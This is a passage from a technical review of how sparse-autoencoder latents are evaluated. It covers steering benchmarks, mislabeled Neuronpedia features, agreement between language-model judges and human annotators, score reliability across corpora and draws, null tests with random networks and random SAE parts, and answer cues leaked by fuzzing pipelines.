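Two replies to AxBench tested this more directly. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) kept the labels but discarded the latents that had little effect on the output. They found the 20 vocabulary tokens that each latent's direction most favors, amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the model's probabilities moved towards one of those tokens, which gave an output score without a judge. With the strictest filter, steering on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580.

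Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. However, their SAEs already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so much of the gain, and most of it at layer 31, must come from other differences in the set-up. The filter multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. It also drops the concepts whose latents fail, while LoRA's average covers all 500. The result shows that a usable subset exists and that researchers can find it with little compute, but it is weak evidence about a typical latent.

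Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the latents' language-model labels with tags that users had assigned to forum posts. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the share of tokens in each post on which each latent was active. They then looked for latents that were often active in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and seldom in others. After removing rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, the SAE steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but it still did worse than prompting.

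Three things changed besides the accuracy of the labels. The tags are simpler targets than Neuronpedia's long phrases, and prompting also improved with them. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each latent and tested only the best matches. The selected latents steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia labels, so selection explains part of the gain. But the SAE had also nearly caught up with prompting on the concept grade, the only grade that depends on the label. Simpler targets alone would have helped both methods, so Jørgensen and Hansen attribute the narrowing of this gap to more accurate labels.

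The language-model judge also made some errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that plainly matched the tag but got a concept grade of 0. In a small trial, Danish students graded some answers more generously than the judge did, but their grades did not clearly favor either method.

The replies make it hard to treat AxBench as a measurement of SAEs alone, because it measures an SAE together with a particular set of labels. A substantial part of the SAEs' shortfall comes from the labels and the choice of latents. No relabelling has brought SAEs level with prompting, though prompting is a demanding comparison because developers train models such as Gemma to follow instructions.

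An SAE with better interpretability scores does not necessarily steer better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared the two across many SAEs and found a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues that labels meant for steering should describe a latent's effect on the output. Its best descriptions combined that information with the text that activates the latent.

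### Choosing latents by stored label

AxBench selected latents by label on a large scale, but a researcher can also do this with a single search. Someone who studies deception might search Neuronpedia for that word, take the latents whose labels contain it, and test the effect of amplifying or removing them. The search can miss relevant latents and return mislabeled ones. The mislabeled latents would probably show no effect, which could look like evidence that the model does not represent deception.

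*SAEExplainer* documents a label that would mislead such a search. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label probably looked right beside the top passages, but new texts written to fit the label failed to activate the latent. A researcher interested in how models handle grammar could easily have chosen this latent. Another latent was labeled as web development instructions but responded to the programming language Dart. These examples were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own explainer, so they show that such errors occur, but not that they are common.

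The hand check in *SAEVerbalizer* is better evidence of how often labels are wrong because its sample was random. About half the labels were wrong among latents with a clear pattern, though with only 45 cases the true share could be roughly a third to two-thirds. Accurate labels were also more common among latents with low index numbers, so someone who browsed the first few hundred entries would overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

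Neuronpedia also stores activation records, which researchers can use without trusting its labels. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 activating sentences per latent from the site and derived their own measures. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, generates new labels from the strongest activating examples and uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check. This is more careful, but a language model also writes the new labels, from the same kind of evidence. If both models had made the same generalization, comparing their labels would not have exposed the mistake about "Hates", whereas running a few new sentences through the SAE would have exposed it without a judge.

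### Anthropic's evaluations without labels

A benchmark can avoid stored labels by showing the judge the passages that activate a feature. Anthropic published two tests of this kind in August 2024, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. Like intruder tests and the benchmark CE-Bench, they don't use explanations of the feature.

The contrastive test arose because Anthropic's researchers often found that a latent they had interpreted as "flower" would activate on a description of one flower and not on another. The test starts from about a hundred concepts, including photosynthesis, sarcasm and the number 7. For each, a model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only the first involves the concept. The researchers look for latents that activate on just one of the two. They then give the judge other passages that activate the latent, and the judge picks the sentence that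 also activates it, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

The sort test is meant to detect latents that are hard to tell apart. The judge sees the passages that most strongly activate each of two latents, plus one more passage, and decides which latent the extra passage is more likely to activate. A latent that responds to several unrelated things should do badly, because its top passages would be a poor guide to the other passages that activate it. Two latents with nearly the same meaning should also do badly, but only if they are paired with each other. The version that Anthropic used to compare SAEs paired latents at random, which makes such pairs rare.

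Anthropic had to choose among candidate metrics with no known right answer to check them against. It trained standard SAEs with different numbers of latents and amounts of training, and kept three metrics that reliably improved as the training loss fell, because in the team's experience a lower loss had meant better latents. This is sensible if the loss is a good guide to the quality of latents, but it limits what the metrics can show beyond the loss. A metric that detected a real fault in low-loss SAEs would have looked unreliable and might have been dropped.

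The researchers then compared six kinds of SAE, each with about 260,000 latents and trained on a medium-sized model. The newer designs scored better than the standard one but about the same as each other, and Anthropic concluded that its tests were probably not precise enough to distinguish them. It suggested choosing between them on other grounds, such as ease of use. The post presents this work as preliminary, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

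These tests avoid the explainer's mistakes, but the judge can still make its own. The contrastive test also depends on the model that writes the sentences. If the second sentence differs from the first in some unintended way, a latent may respond to that difference while the judge checks for the intended one.

### What judged scores can cover

The best argument for using a judge is that it can cover more of an SAE's latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that labelled data exist for only a small part of what a language model represents. When SAEBench's sparse probing uses one latent per task, its 35 tasks examine at most 35 latents of an SAE that may have 65,000. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes a later version with 113 datasets, which raises the maximum to 113. These latents are also the best match for each concept, so an SAE can score well no matter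 how many of its other latents are meaningless.

A language-model judge can score any latent that is active often enough to supply passages, including latents for concepts that nobody thought to list. This matters for safety work, where the properties of interest may have no labelled dataset. SAEBench scores a random sample of 1,000 latents, which can represent all the active latents in the SAE.

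People can also read the passages for a random sample of latents, as *SAEVerbalizer* did. A sample of 200 is enough to estimate the share of latents with a coherent pattern to within about six percentage points. But SAEBench covers more than 200 SAEs, so checking each one this way would mean reading the passages for over 40,000 latents.

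## How far judged scores agree with people and with themselves

People can check a language-model judge on a small sample of latents. Researchers have also compared judges with one another and repeated a measurement under slightly different conditions.

### Agreement with people

In its 2023 study of neurons, OpenAI had contractors write and evaluate explanations, and concluded that GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports a similar comparison for 100 SAE latents. Human explanations had median scores of 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, almost identical to Llama 70B's. On simulation, human explanations scored 0.36 and Llama's scored 0.29. Whether people explain latents better than a model therefore seems to depend on the scoring task.

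The same researchers also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages, from 1 for an explanation unrelated to the text to 4 for one that describes where the latent is active. The study covered 700 passages, at least five for each explanation, but the paper does not report how many raters there were or who they were. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with scores from fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two cheaper methods had much lower correlations: 0.32 for measuring the similarity between embeddings of the explanation and the passage (vectors that represent their meaning), and 0.34 for testing whether the explanation makes the passage easier for a language model to predict.

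With only 81 explanations, the 95% ranges are wide, at about 0.56 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection, so the ranking of the three main methods is uncertain.

The ratings may also be too high for broad explanations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most human studies only check whether an explanation matches the inputs that activate a neuron most, which measures recall but not precision. The same objection probably applies to the 81-explanation study, because its top rating assumes a passage in which the latent is active. A rater could give full marks to "the word 'stop'" for a latent that is active only on "don't stop".

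Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, had people do the judge's task instead of rating explanations. Three annotators from their university, with high-school-level English, worked on 30 latents from SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, they read the passages that the explainer had seen, wrote their own explanation, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the latent, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini predicted from a language model's explanation rather than its human counterparts' explanations, so the comparison covers both writing explanations and predicting from them.

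| Annotator | Predictions matching GPT-5-mini | Correlation of the latents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 0.74 |

### Why 97% agreement can go with a correlation of 0.74

The match rate compares individual predictions, while the correlation compares the scores of whole latents. A latent's score is the share of its 15 passages that the person or the model classified correctly, so scores differ in steps of 1/15. GPT-5-mini's average score on these SAEs was about 0.92, or roughly 14 out of 15. Most latents must therefore have scored within a step or two of each other, and a single disagreement could change their order.

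A match rate of 97.3% means about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. On each of these passages exactly one of the two was right, so the disagreement moves their scores for that latent one step apart. If the 12 disagreements fell on 12 different latents, the other 18 latents would have identical scores. When two sets of scores have the same average and the same spread, their correlation is

r = 1 − d² / (2s²)

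where d² is the average squared difference between the paired scores and s is the standard deviation of the scores across latents. Measured in steps, d² is 12/30, or 0.4. The correlation is then 0.74 if s is about 0.9 steps, or 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is a plausible spread for scores that are nearly all high. If the latents had differed from each other twice as much, the same 12 disagreements would have given a correlation above 0.9.

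The correlations are also imprecise because each is based on 30 latents. Annotator 3 had a higher correlation than annotator 1, despite disagreeing with the model on more passages (11 versus 10). Jin and colleagues do not report how well the annotators agreed with each other, so it is hard to know whether 0.74 is low for this task.

The match rate has a different weakness because many of the passages are easy. In an example that Jin and colleagues print, the explanation is about round shapes, and nine of the 15 passages have nothing to do with roundness, so anyone would reject them. The high match rate is still informative, though. If a third of the passages activate the latent, two people who guessed at that rate would agree only 56% of the time.

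More seriously, people and the model appear to make the same mistakes. If the 30 latents were typical, GPT-5-mini's average score of 0.92 means it was wrong on about 35 of the 450 passages. The annotator disagreed with it on only 12 passages, so the annotator can have been right on at most 12 of those 35 and made the same mistake on about two-thirds of them or more. The study is good evidence that GPT-5-mini does this task much as a person would, but it can't show that either has understood the latent, and comparing their answers won't reveal a pattern that both miss.

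### Agreement between judges

A weaker judge gives lower scores to the same explanations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the median detection score was 0.70 with Llama 8B as the judge, 0.74 with Llama 70B and 0.72 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same order, fuzzing scores were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.76, and simulation scores were 0.26, 0.29 and 0.33. Only the simulation scores rose from Llama 70B to Claude.

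When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge, the average scores of their five SAE designs fell by between 0.002 and 0.009, and the designs stayed in the same order. The two judges' scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. These results suggest that the choice between these two judges matters little, although the average scores from Chen's Llama and Gemini judges differed much more.

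Two judges can also agree on a ranking that means little. GPT-5-mini gave four of the five designs average scores between 0.912 and 0.924, with Matryoshka the lowest of the four. When Jin and colleagues trained each of these four designs five times from different random starting points, the averages were between 0.930 and 0.931, with uncertainties of 0.005 to 0.012, and Matryoshka tied for first. The fifth design, TopK, had scored 0.876 with GPT-5-mini and 0.874 with GPT-5. Its gap from the other four is much less likely to come from the judge.

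### Repeating the measurement

van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a latent keeps its score when researchers change something that should not matter. They studied reliability, meaning whether a score repeats, and left aside validity, meaning whether it measures interpretability. A judge that misreads a latent in the same way every time would be reliable and wrong.

They used SAEs for two models: Pythia-160M, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. For most experiments they aimed for about 250 active latents per model, and Gemini Flash was always the judge. They computed scores for simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth metric, purity. For purity, the judge grades how clearly each passage expresses the explained concept, and the score is high if the passages with the strongest activations are the ones that express it. The researchers then varied one thing at a time:

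- the corpus, using the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub
- the draw, meaning which ten passages they picked at random from the 100 that activate the latent most, with five draws per latent
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, using the original explanation and three paraphrases

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

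ICC = σ²between / (σ²between + σ²within)

The first variance, σ²between, measures lasting differences between latents, and the second, σ²within, measures how much the same latent's score changes from one condition to another. If σ²between is 3 and σ²within is 1, the ICC is 0.75, which the researchers count as good. They call anything below 0.5 poor. An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero if the latents' average scores differ less than expected from noise alone.

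Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

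Rewording an explanation hardly affects its simulation or detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which could have made the scores more consistent, but paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini gave similar results for both metrics. Scores vary far more when the passages change. For one latent in Pythia-160M, all five draws of passages led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The test passages must have caused most of that range, and a researcher who compared only the explanations would not have noticed a problem.

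van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable metric overall, although its ICC is also poor when the draw or the corpus changes. They call fuzzing unreliable under every condition. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which fuzzing agreed best with people. But fuzzing scores here averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, where chance is 0.5, compared with a median of about 0.76 in the earlier study. If nearly every latent scores close to chance, there are few lasting differences for any repeat to recover. The result may therefore say more about this version of the test than about fuzzing in general.

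A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret than one across draws, because the latent may be specialized. One latent in Pythia-160M got explanations about bacteria and disease on ordinary text and about computer viruses on GitHub code, and its simulation score was fairly high on both. Another scored 0.81 on the Pile, where its explanation was about products and services, and 0.44 on Wikipedia, where its explanation was about disclosures and directives. van der Ben and colleagues accept that such changes can reflect what the latent does. However, they found poor reliability even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text, so specialization is a less convincing reason for the low ICC there.

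### Pipeline choices and SAE design

The researchers also estimated how much each choice contributes to the variation in scores. Their statistical model treats a score as an overall average plus separate contributions from the latent, the corpus, the draw, the explainer and the SAE design. The share of a factor f is

share of f = σ²f / σ²total

In the paper's text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M and the SAE design for less than 7%, but in its results table the figures are 50% and 2%. For detection scores, the corpus accounted for the largest share of the variance on both models, at 60% and 46%. In every case, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the choice among standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

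Some comparisons of SAE designs can still be informative. Latents from different SAEs cannot be matched one to one, so the design's share of the variance can only reflect differences between group averages. The draw's share also includes changes in the scores of individual latents, many of which cancel out in an average. In detection on Pythia-160M, the average scores of the three designs differed by up to 0.021 and those of the five draws by up to 0.018, yet the draw accounts for 20% of the variance and the design for 1%.

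The differences between designs were still mostly small, and they were inconsistent. On Pythia-160M, the largest gap was on simulation, where the standard SAE beat Matryoshka by 0.44 standard deviations, but the two were equal on fuzzing. Apertus-8B had a larger gap on detection, where BatchTopK averaged 0.70 and the other two about 0.62, a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Van der Ben and colleagues nevertheless describe all the differences on that model as small.

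### Why averages can repeat when rankings do not

Detection on Pythia-160M shows that noise affects averages and single latents differently. Within one draw, the latents' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.055. The ICC was 0.18, so only 18% of the variance comes from lasting differences between latents. This gives a standard deviation of 0.023 for the lasting differences and 0.050 for the noise.

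Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of latents, so for the 239 latents in this experiment it is 0.050/√239, or about 0.003. The five averages ranged from 0.611 to 0.629, a spread somewhat wider than expected from that noise but still close.

Noise makes individual latents hard to rank. Two latents' lasting scores typically differ by about 0.023, but the noise in the difference between their measured scores is about 0.07, so the better latent scores higher only about 63% of the time. The order is close to random at the top of the ranking, where researchers usually look. The paper's overlap figures imply that the top ten latents in one draw and the top ten in another had, on average, fewer than one in common. Paraphrasing the explanations preserved nine of the top ten.

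Only one of the top ten latents stayed in the top ten when the explainer changed, even though the ICC was 0.75. The ICC is calculated over all the latents, so a high value doesn't guarantee a stable top ten. Ties may also contribute to the instability, because detection scores in this study moved in steps of about 0.05.

Simulation did worse, because even its average score varied widely between draws. Over the five draws, the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia-160M and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus-8B. Independent random variation in each latent's score can't explain this, since it should have moved an average over 239 latents by only about 0.02. Something must have affected most latents in a draw at once, and van der Ben and colleagues do not identify it. Their version of simulation may also differ from OpenAI's. They describe it as predicting activations token by token, but according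 to the prompt they print, the judge gives one number per passage.

If every latent's score shifts by the same amount between draws, the ICC for draws falls but the ranking stays the same, so the ICC alone might overstate how much the ranking changed. But a shared shift can't explain why the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped no more than chance would predict.

### Which uses are at risk

Unstable rankings can make it unreliable to select individual latents by score, as researchers do when they choose latents to steer with, trace through a model or read by hand. Discarding latents whose explanations score below a threshold is also unreliable, because many near the threshold would pass on one draw and fail on another. If a paper presents its ten best-scoring latents as examples, those latents may have ranked highest by chance.

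Comparing average scores is safer when researchers use the same corpus, passages, explainer and judge for every SAE. Detection averages over a few hundred latents can then support a claim about a fairly large difference. Simulation and purity averages from a single draw can't, because they varied too much between draws. Comparing averages from different papers is riskier for all four metrics, since papers usually differ in several of these choices.

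The corpus also determines which latents get a score. For Pythia-160M, 258 of the sampled latents were active in the Pile sample but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample, so the average scores from the two corpora may describe different sets of latents.

van der Ben and colleagues studied one layer of each model and did not vary the judge. They also did not test every combination of choices, and they treat their variance estimates as approximate. They recommend that anyone reporting such scores first repeat the scoring with several random draws. If the ICC is below 0.5, or the top latents overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts, they advise caution in using the scores.

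Averaging scores over repeated draws can also make them more reliable by reducing noise. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, raising the ICC for detection on Pythia-160M from 0.18 to 0.75 would take about 14 draws per latent. Each draw uses ten active and ten inactive passages, so each latent would need about 280 passages instead of 20. On Apertus-8B, where the ICC was 0.07, reaching 0.75 would take about 40 draws.

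## Tests in which the score ought to be low

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers can check for this with a null test, in which they run the usual procedure on something that lacks the property they want to measure and see whether the score falls. If it stays high, a high score is not enough to show that something has the property, though it may still have it.

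The conclusion to draw from a failed null test depends on what the null lacks. An SAE trained on a network with random weights has no learned computation to find, although the network's input is still real text. An SAE with random directions may still have learned when each latent should activate. If a rule that doesn't use the explanation scores well, the answers must be predictable from the test items alone.

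### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- the model at step 0, before any training
- a fully randomized model, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace the trained values in each weight matrix
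- a partly randomized model, which keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) and the corresponding output weights
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that a word has a different vector each time it appears

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector had entries, and used 32 latents per token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 random latents from each SAE and judged the explanations by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

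On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. Detection scores were also similar for trained and randomized models. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored relatively low, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained some SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the size of the SAEs on Pythia-160M. But each average comes from only 100 latents, and they repeated the experiment with several random seeds only on Pythia-70M, so they could have missed a small difference.

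On Pythia-1B they also tried very small SAEs, with two latents per activation entry and four active at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but their interpretability scores stayed about the same. Each score covers a single latent, so it does not measure how much of the activations an SAE leaves out.

### Features that exist without training

The latents from random networks were interpretable partly because many respond to a single word. In the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent is active on "papers", whether the text is about sandpaper, student essays or vehicle documents. A latent from the fully randomized model is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". By contrast, one latent from the trained model is active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development agencies.

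Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation, in the passages that activate it most strongly, that falls on token t. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3, using base-2 logarithms. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models, it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way.

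An SAE can find such single-word latents even in an untrained network. A random network turns the embedding of "papers" into an arbitrary vector, but much the same one each time. More generally, if an input x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse sum with different directions, so an SAE can still find the parts. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that a small random network can make its input easier to represent sparsely, even when that input is Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect matters more. The noise control suggests that a high interpretability score requires consistent token vectors, but that control used trained weights, so the result may not hold for a random network.

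This makes the result weaker evidence against the judge. A latent that is active on "papers" is easy to explain, and a judge is right to give the explanation a high score. But a high average score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues draw the same distinction, and do not claim that SAEs capture nothing more from trained models than from random ones. Their plots of individual latents show a difference that is not visible in the averages. In randomized models, latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens tended to have lower scores. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still scored well.

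Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with several SAEBench metrics. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the finished Pythia-1B and of its untrained step-0 version. Detection scores were only slightly higher for the finished model. Sparse probing and spurious correlation removal separated the two clearly, and the step-0 model's SAEs did about as well as, or worse than, a probe on individual activation entries.

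Some of that gap comes from the networks themselves. Probes trained directly on the activations reached 94% accuracy for the finished model and 84% for the random one, so an SAE on the random network had less information available. The 84% also shows that tasks such as identifying a document's language or topic can largely be done from the words alone.

A metric can fail this test even if it doesn't use a language-model judge. On targeted probe perturbation, the random network's SAEs scored higher than the trained network's. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because the metric measures changes in probe accuracy, and the probes started with much lower accuracy in the random network. They designed the metric to compare SAEs on the same model.

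They also suggest that their use of detection, rather than the fuzzing used for Heap's main results, may partly explain why the studies differ. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted Heap's result but attributed part of it to the scoring pipeline. But the studies largely agree on interpretability scores, which were similar for trained and randomized models in one study and only slightly different in the other. The choice between detection and fuzzing cannot explain much of the difference between the studies, since the trained and randomized models in Heap and colleagues' study had similar scores on both.

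### SAEs with random parts

A random network changes what the SAE has to describe. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random. Besides the SAEs with frozen and nearly frozen decoder directions, they trained an SAE with a frozen encoder, in which each latent responds to a random weighted sum of the activation entries. Training can change only a latent's activation threshold and decoder direction. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. The causal editing scores come from the RAVEL test in SAEBench.

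| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline figure is the best baseline's score on that metric, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on causal editing, and the editing score comes from the nearly frozen decoder, which does worse on probing.

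For the interpretability scores, GPT-4o-mini explained 200 random latents per SAE from up to 15 of the passages that activated each one most strongly. For each latent, it then classified 50 passages that activated it and 50 that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the one with the nearly frozen decoder averaged 0.88. In the SAE with the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

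One would expect these results if the score mainly reflects the encoder. The judge predicts when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, not the decoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn a sensible activation pattern for each latent, so it is a poor null for an interpretability score. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a much better null, and its score did fall. It did not fall to chance for every latent, probably because a random direction with a high threshold will sometimes select a group of similar tokens.

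The nearly frozen decoder, the baseline that came closest overall, must keep each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which limits what it can learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature direction lying that close to any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the SAE almost certainly cannot represent such a feature exactly.

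A latent that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still get much closer to a feature than a random direction would. In 2,304 dimensions, the feature is nearly always close to perpendicular to that starting direction, and training can then raise the latent's cosine similarity with the feature to about √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. The good performance of these constrained latents on causal editing is therefore not evidence that random directions would do as well.

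Korznikov and colleagues also tested tighter limits. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 lowers the attainable 0.6 to about 0.31, but sparse probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. This supports their view that the metrics are not very sensitive to the exact directions. They also found that ordinary SAEs stay near their random starting points early in training. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE had changed most of its directions only slightly, but its explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with a final 0.86. The nearly frozen SAE may therefore be closer to a briefly trained SAE than to a random one.

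The causal-editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves other attributes unchanged. An edit with no effect would get 0 on the first measure and close to 1 on the second, or about 0.5 overall. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores are not very informative. On layer 12, where the trained SAE scored well above 0.5, the frozen-decoder baseline lost about three-quarters of that margin and the frozen-encoder baseline about a third.

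The claim that the stricter baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each metric, across two models, two SAE designs and several baselines. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of sparse probing and 20 of causal editing. Six of the ten non-significant editing results came from the nearly frozen decoder, and the other four came from layer 19 of Gemma, where no SAE did much better than an edit with no effect. With three training runs per SAE, a non-significant result is also weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

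The sparse probing result is more convincing. On layer 12, the frozen decoder's improvement over chance was 87% of the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. An accuracy of 0.72 looks less impressive when compared with 0.69 for random directions than with 0.5 for guessing.

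They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and comparing the results metric by metric. On Gemma this takes fairly little compute, about 12 hours on one GPU per SAE. They present the work as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

A random baseline can differ from the trained SAE in ways other than being random. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) used SAEs with random decoders as a control, and these had more active latents than the trained SAEs in every setting and still reconstructed worse. Any difference on another metric could come partly from the difference in sparsity.

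Null tests have also shown that some metrics based on human annotations instead of a judge do not reliably distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, on photographs of birds and everyday scenes. One existing metric, MS, hardly distinguished the three. Another, CKNNA, was lower for random activations than for the trained SAEs, but higher for the untrained SAE. Only TAPAScore and the paper's own matching scores clearly separated the trained SAEs from both nulls.

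### Rules that never read the explanation

The remaining null test keeps the network and the SAE unchanged but removes the explanation. If a rule can classify the test items without the explanation, a judge's high score on the same items is not enough evidence that the explanation is good.

Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for one SAE on GPT-2 small. The runs covered 500 random latents, and almost all used Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Each run had 20 passages that activate the latent and five that do not. Neuronpedia had cut the activating passages to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the strongest activation was on the ninth token in 91.3% of them.

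An invented item shows how this gives the answer away. Suppose a latent's explanation is "harbors and ports", and treat each word as one token. An activating passage might read:

We walked down the hill towards the old **harbor** and watched the small boats come back in

The pipeline marks the tokens where the latent is strongly active, here only "harbor", the ninth. A passage that does not activate the latent has no such tokens, so the pipeline marks some arbitrary ones:

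The committee **will** publish its **final** report on the budget before **the** end of **next** month probably

A judge should accept the first set of marks because a harbor fits the explanation, and reject the second because "will", "final", "the" and "next" do not. But a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked also gets both right, and would do so even if the explanation were about chemistry. The pipeline restarts its random number generator for each passage, so the arbitrary marks are in the same positions in all of a latent's negative passages, and almost never in the middle.

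On the 500 latents, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the judges averaged 0.838. The rule scored higher than Gemini on 312 runs and lower on 59, and higher than Llama on 437 and lower on 23.

Even the number of marks can distinguish negative passages from activating ones, and a rule that uses only this count scored 0.969. Negative passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9, because the pipeline bases the number of marks in negative passages on all active tokens, but marks only strongly active tokens in activating passages.

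### How widespread the cues are

The cues vary between pipelines. Chen also found 27 newer Neuronpedia runs, on 12 latents of Gemma-2-2B, that use longer passages in which the peak can fall anywhere. The middle-token rule scored 0.552 on these, but the count rule scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the judges. The current version of EleutherAI's scoring code no longer centers its passages by default, but it always marks the same position in the negatives. A rule that answers "yes" unless that position is marked scored 0.978 on items that Chen built with the code. The code had also shown the explainer 10 of the 50 test examples for each latent.

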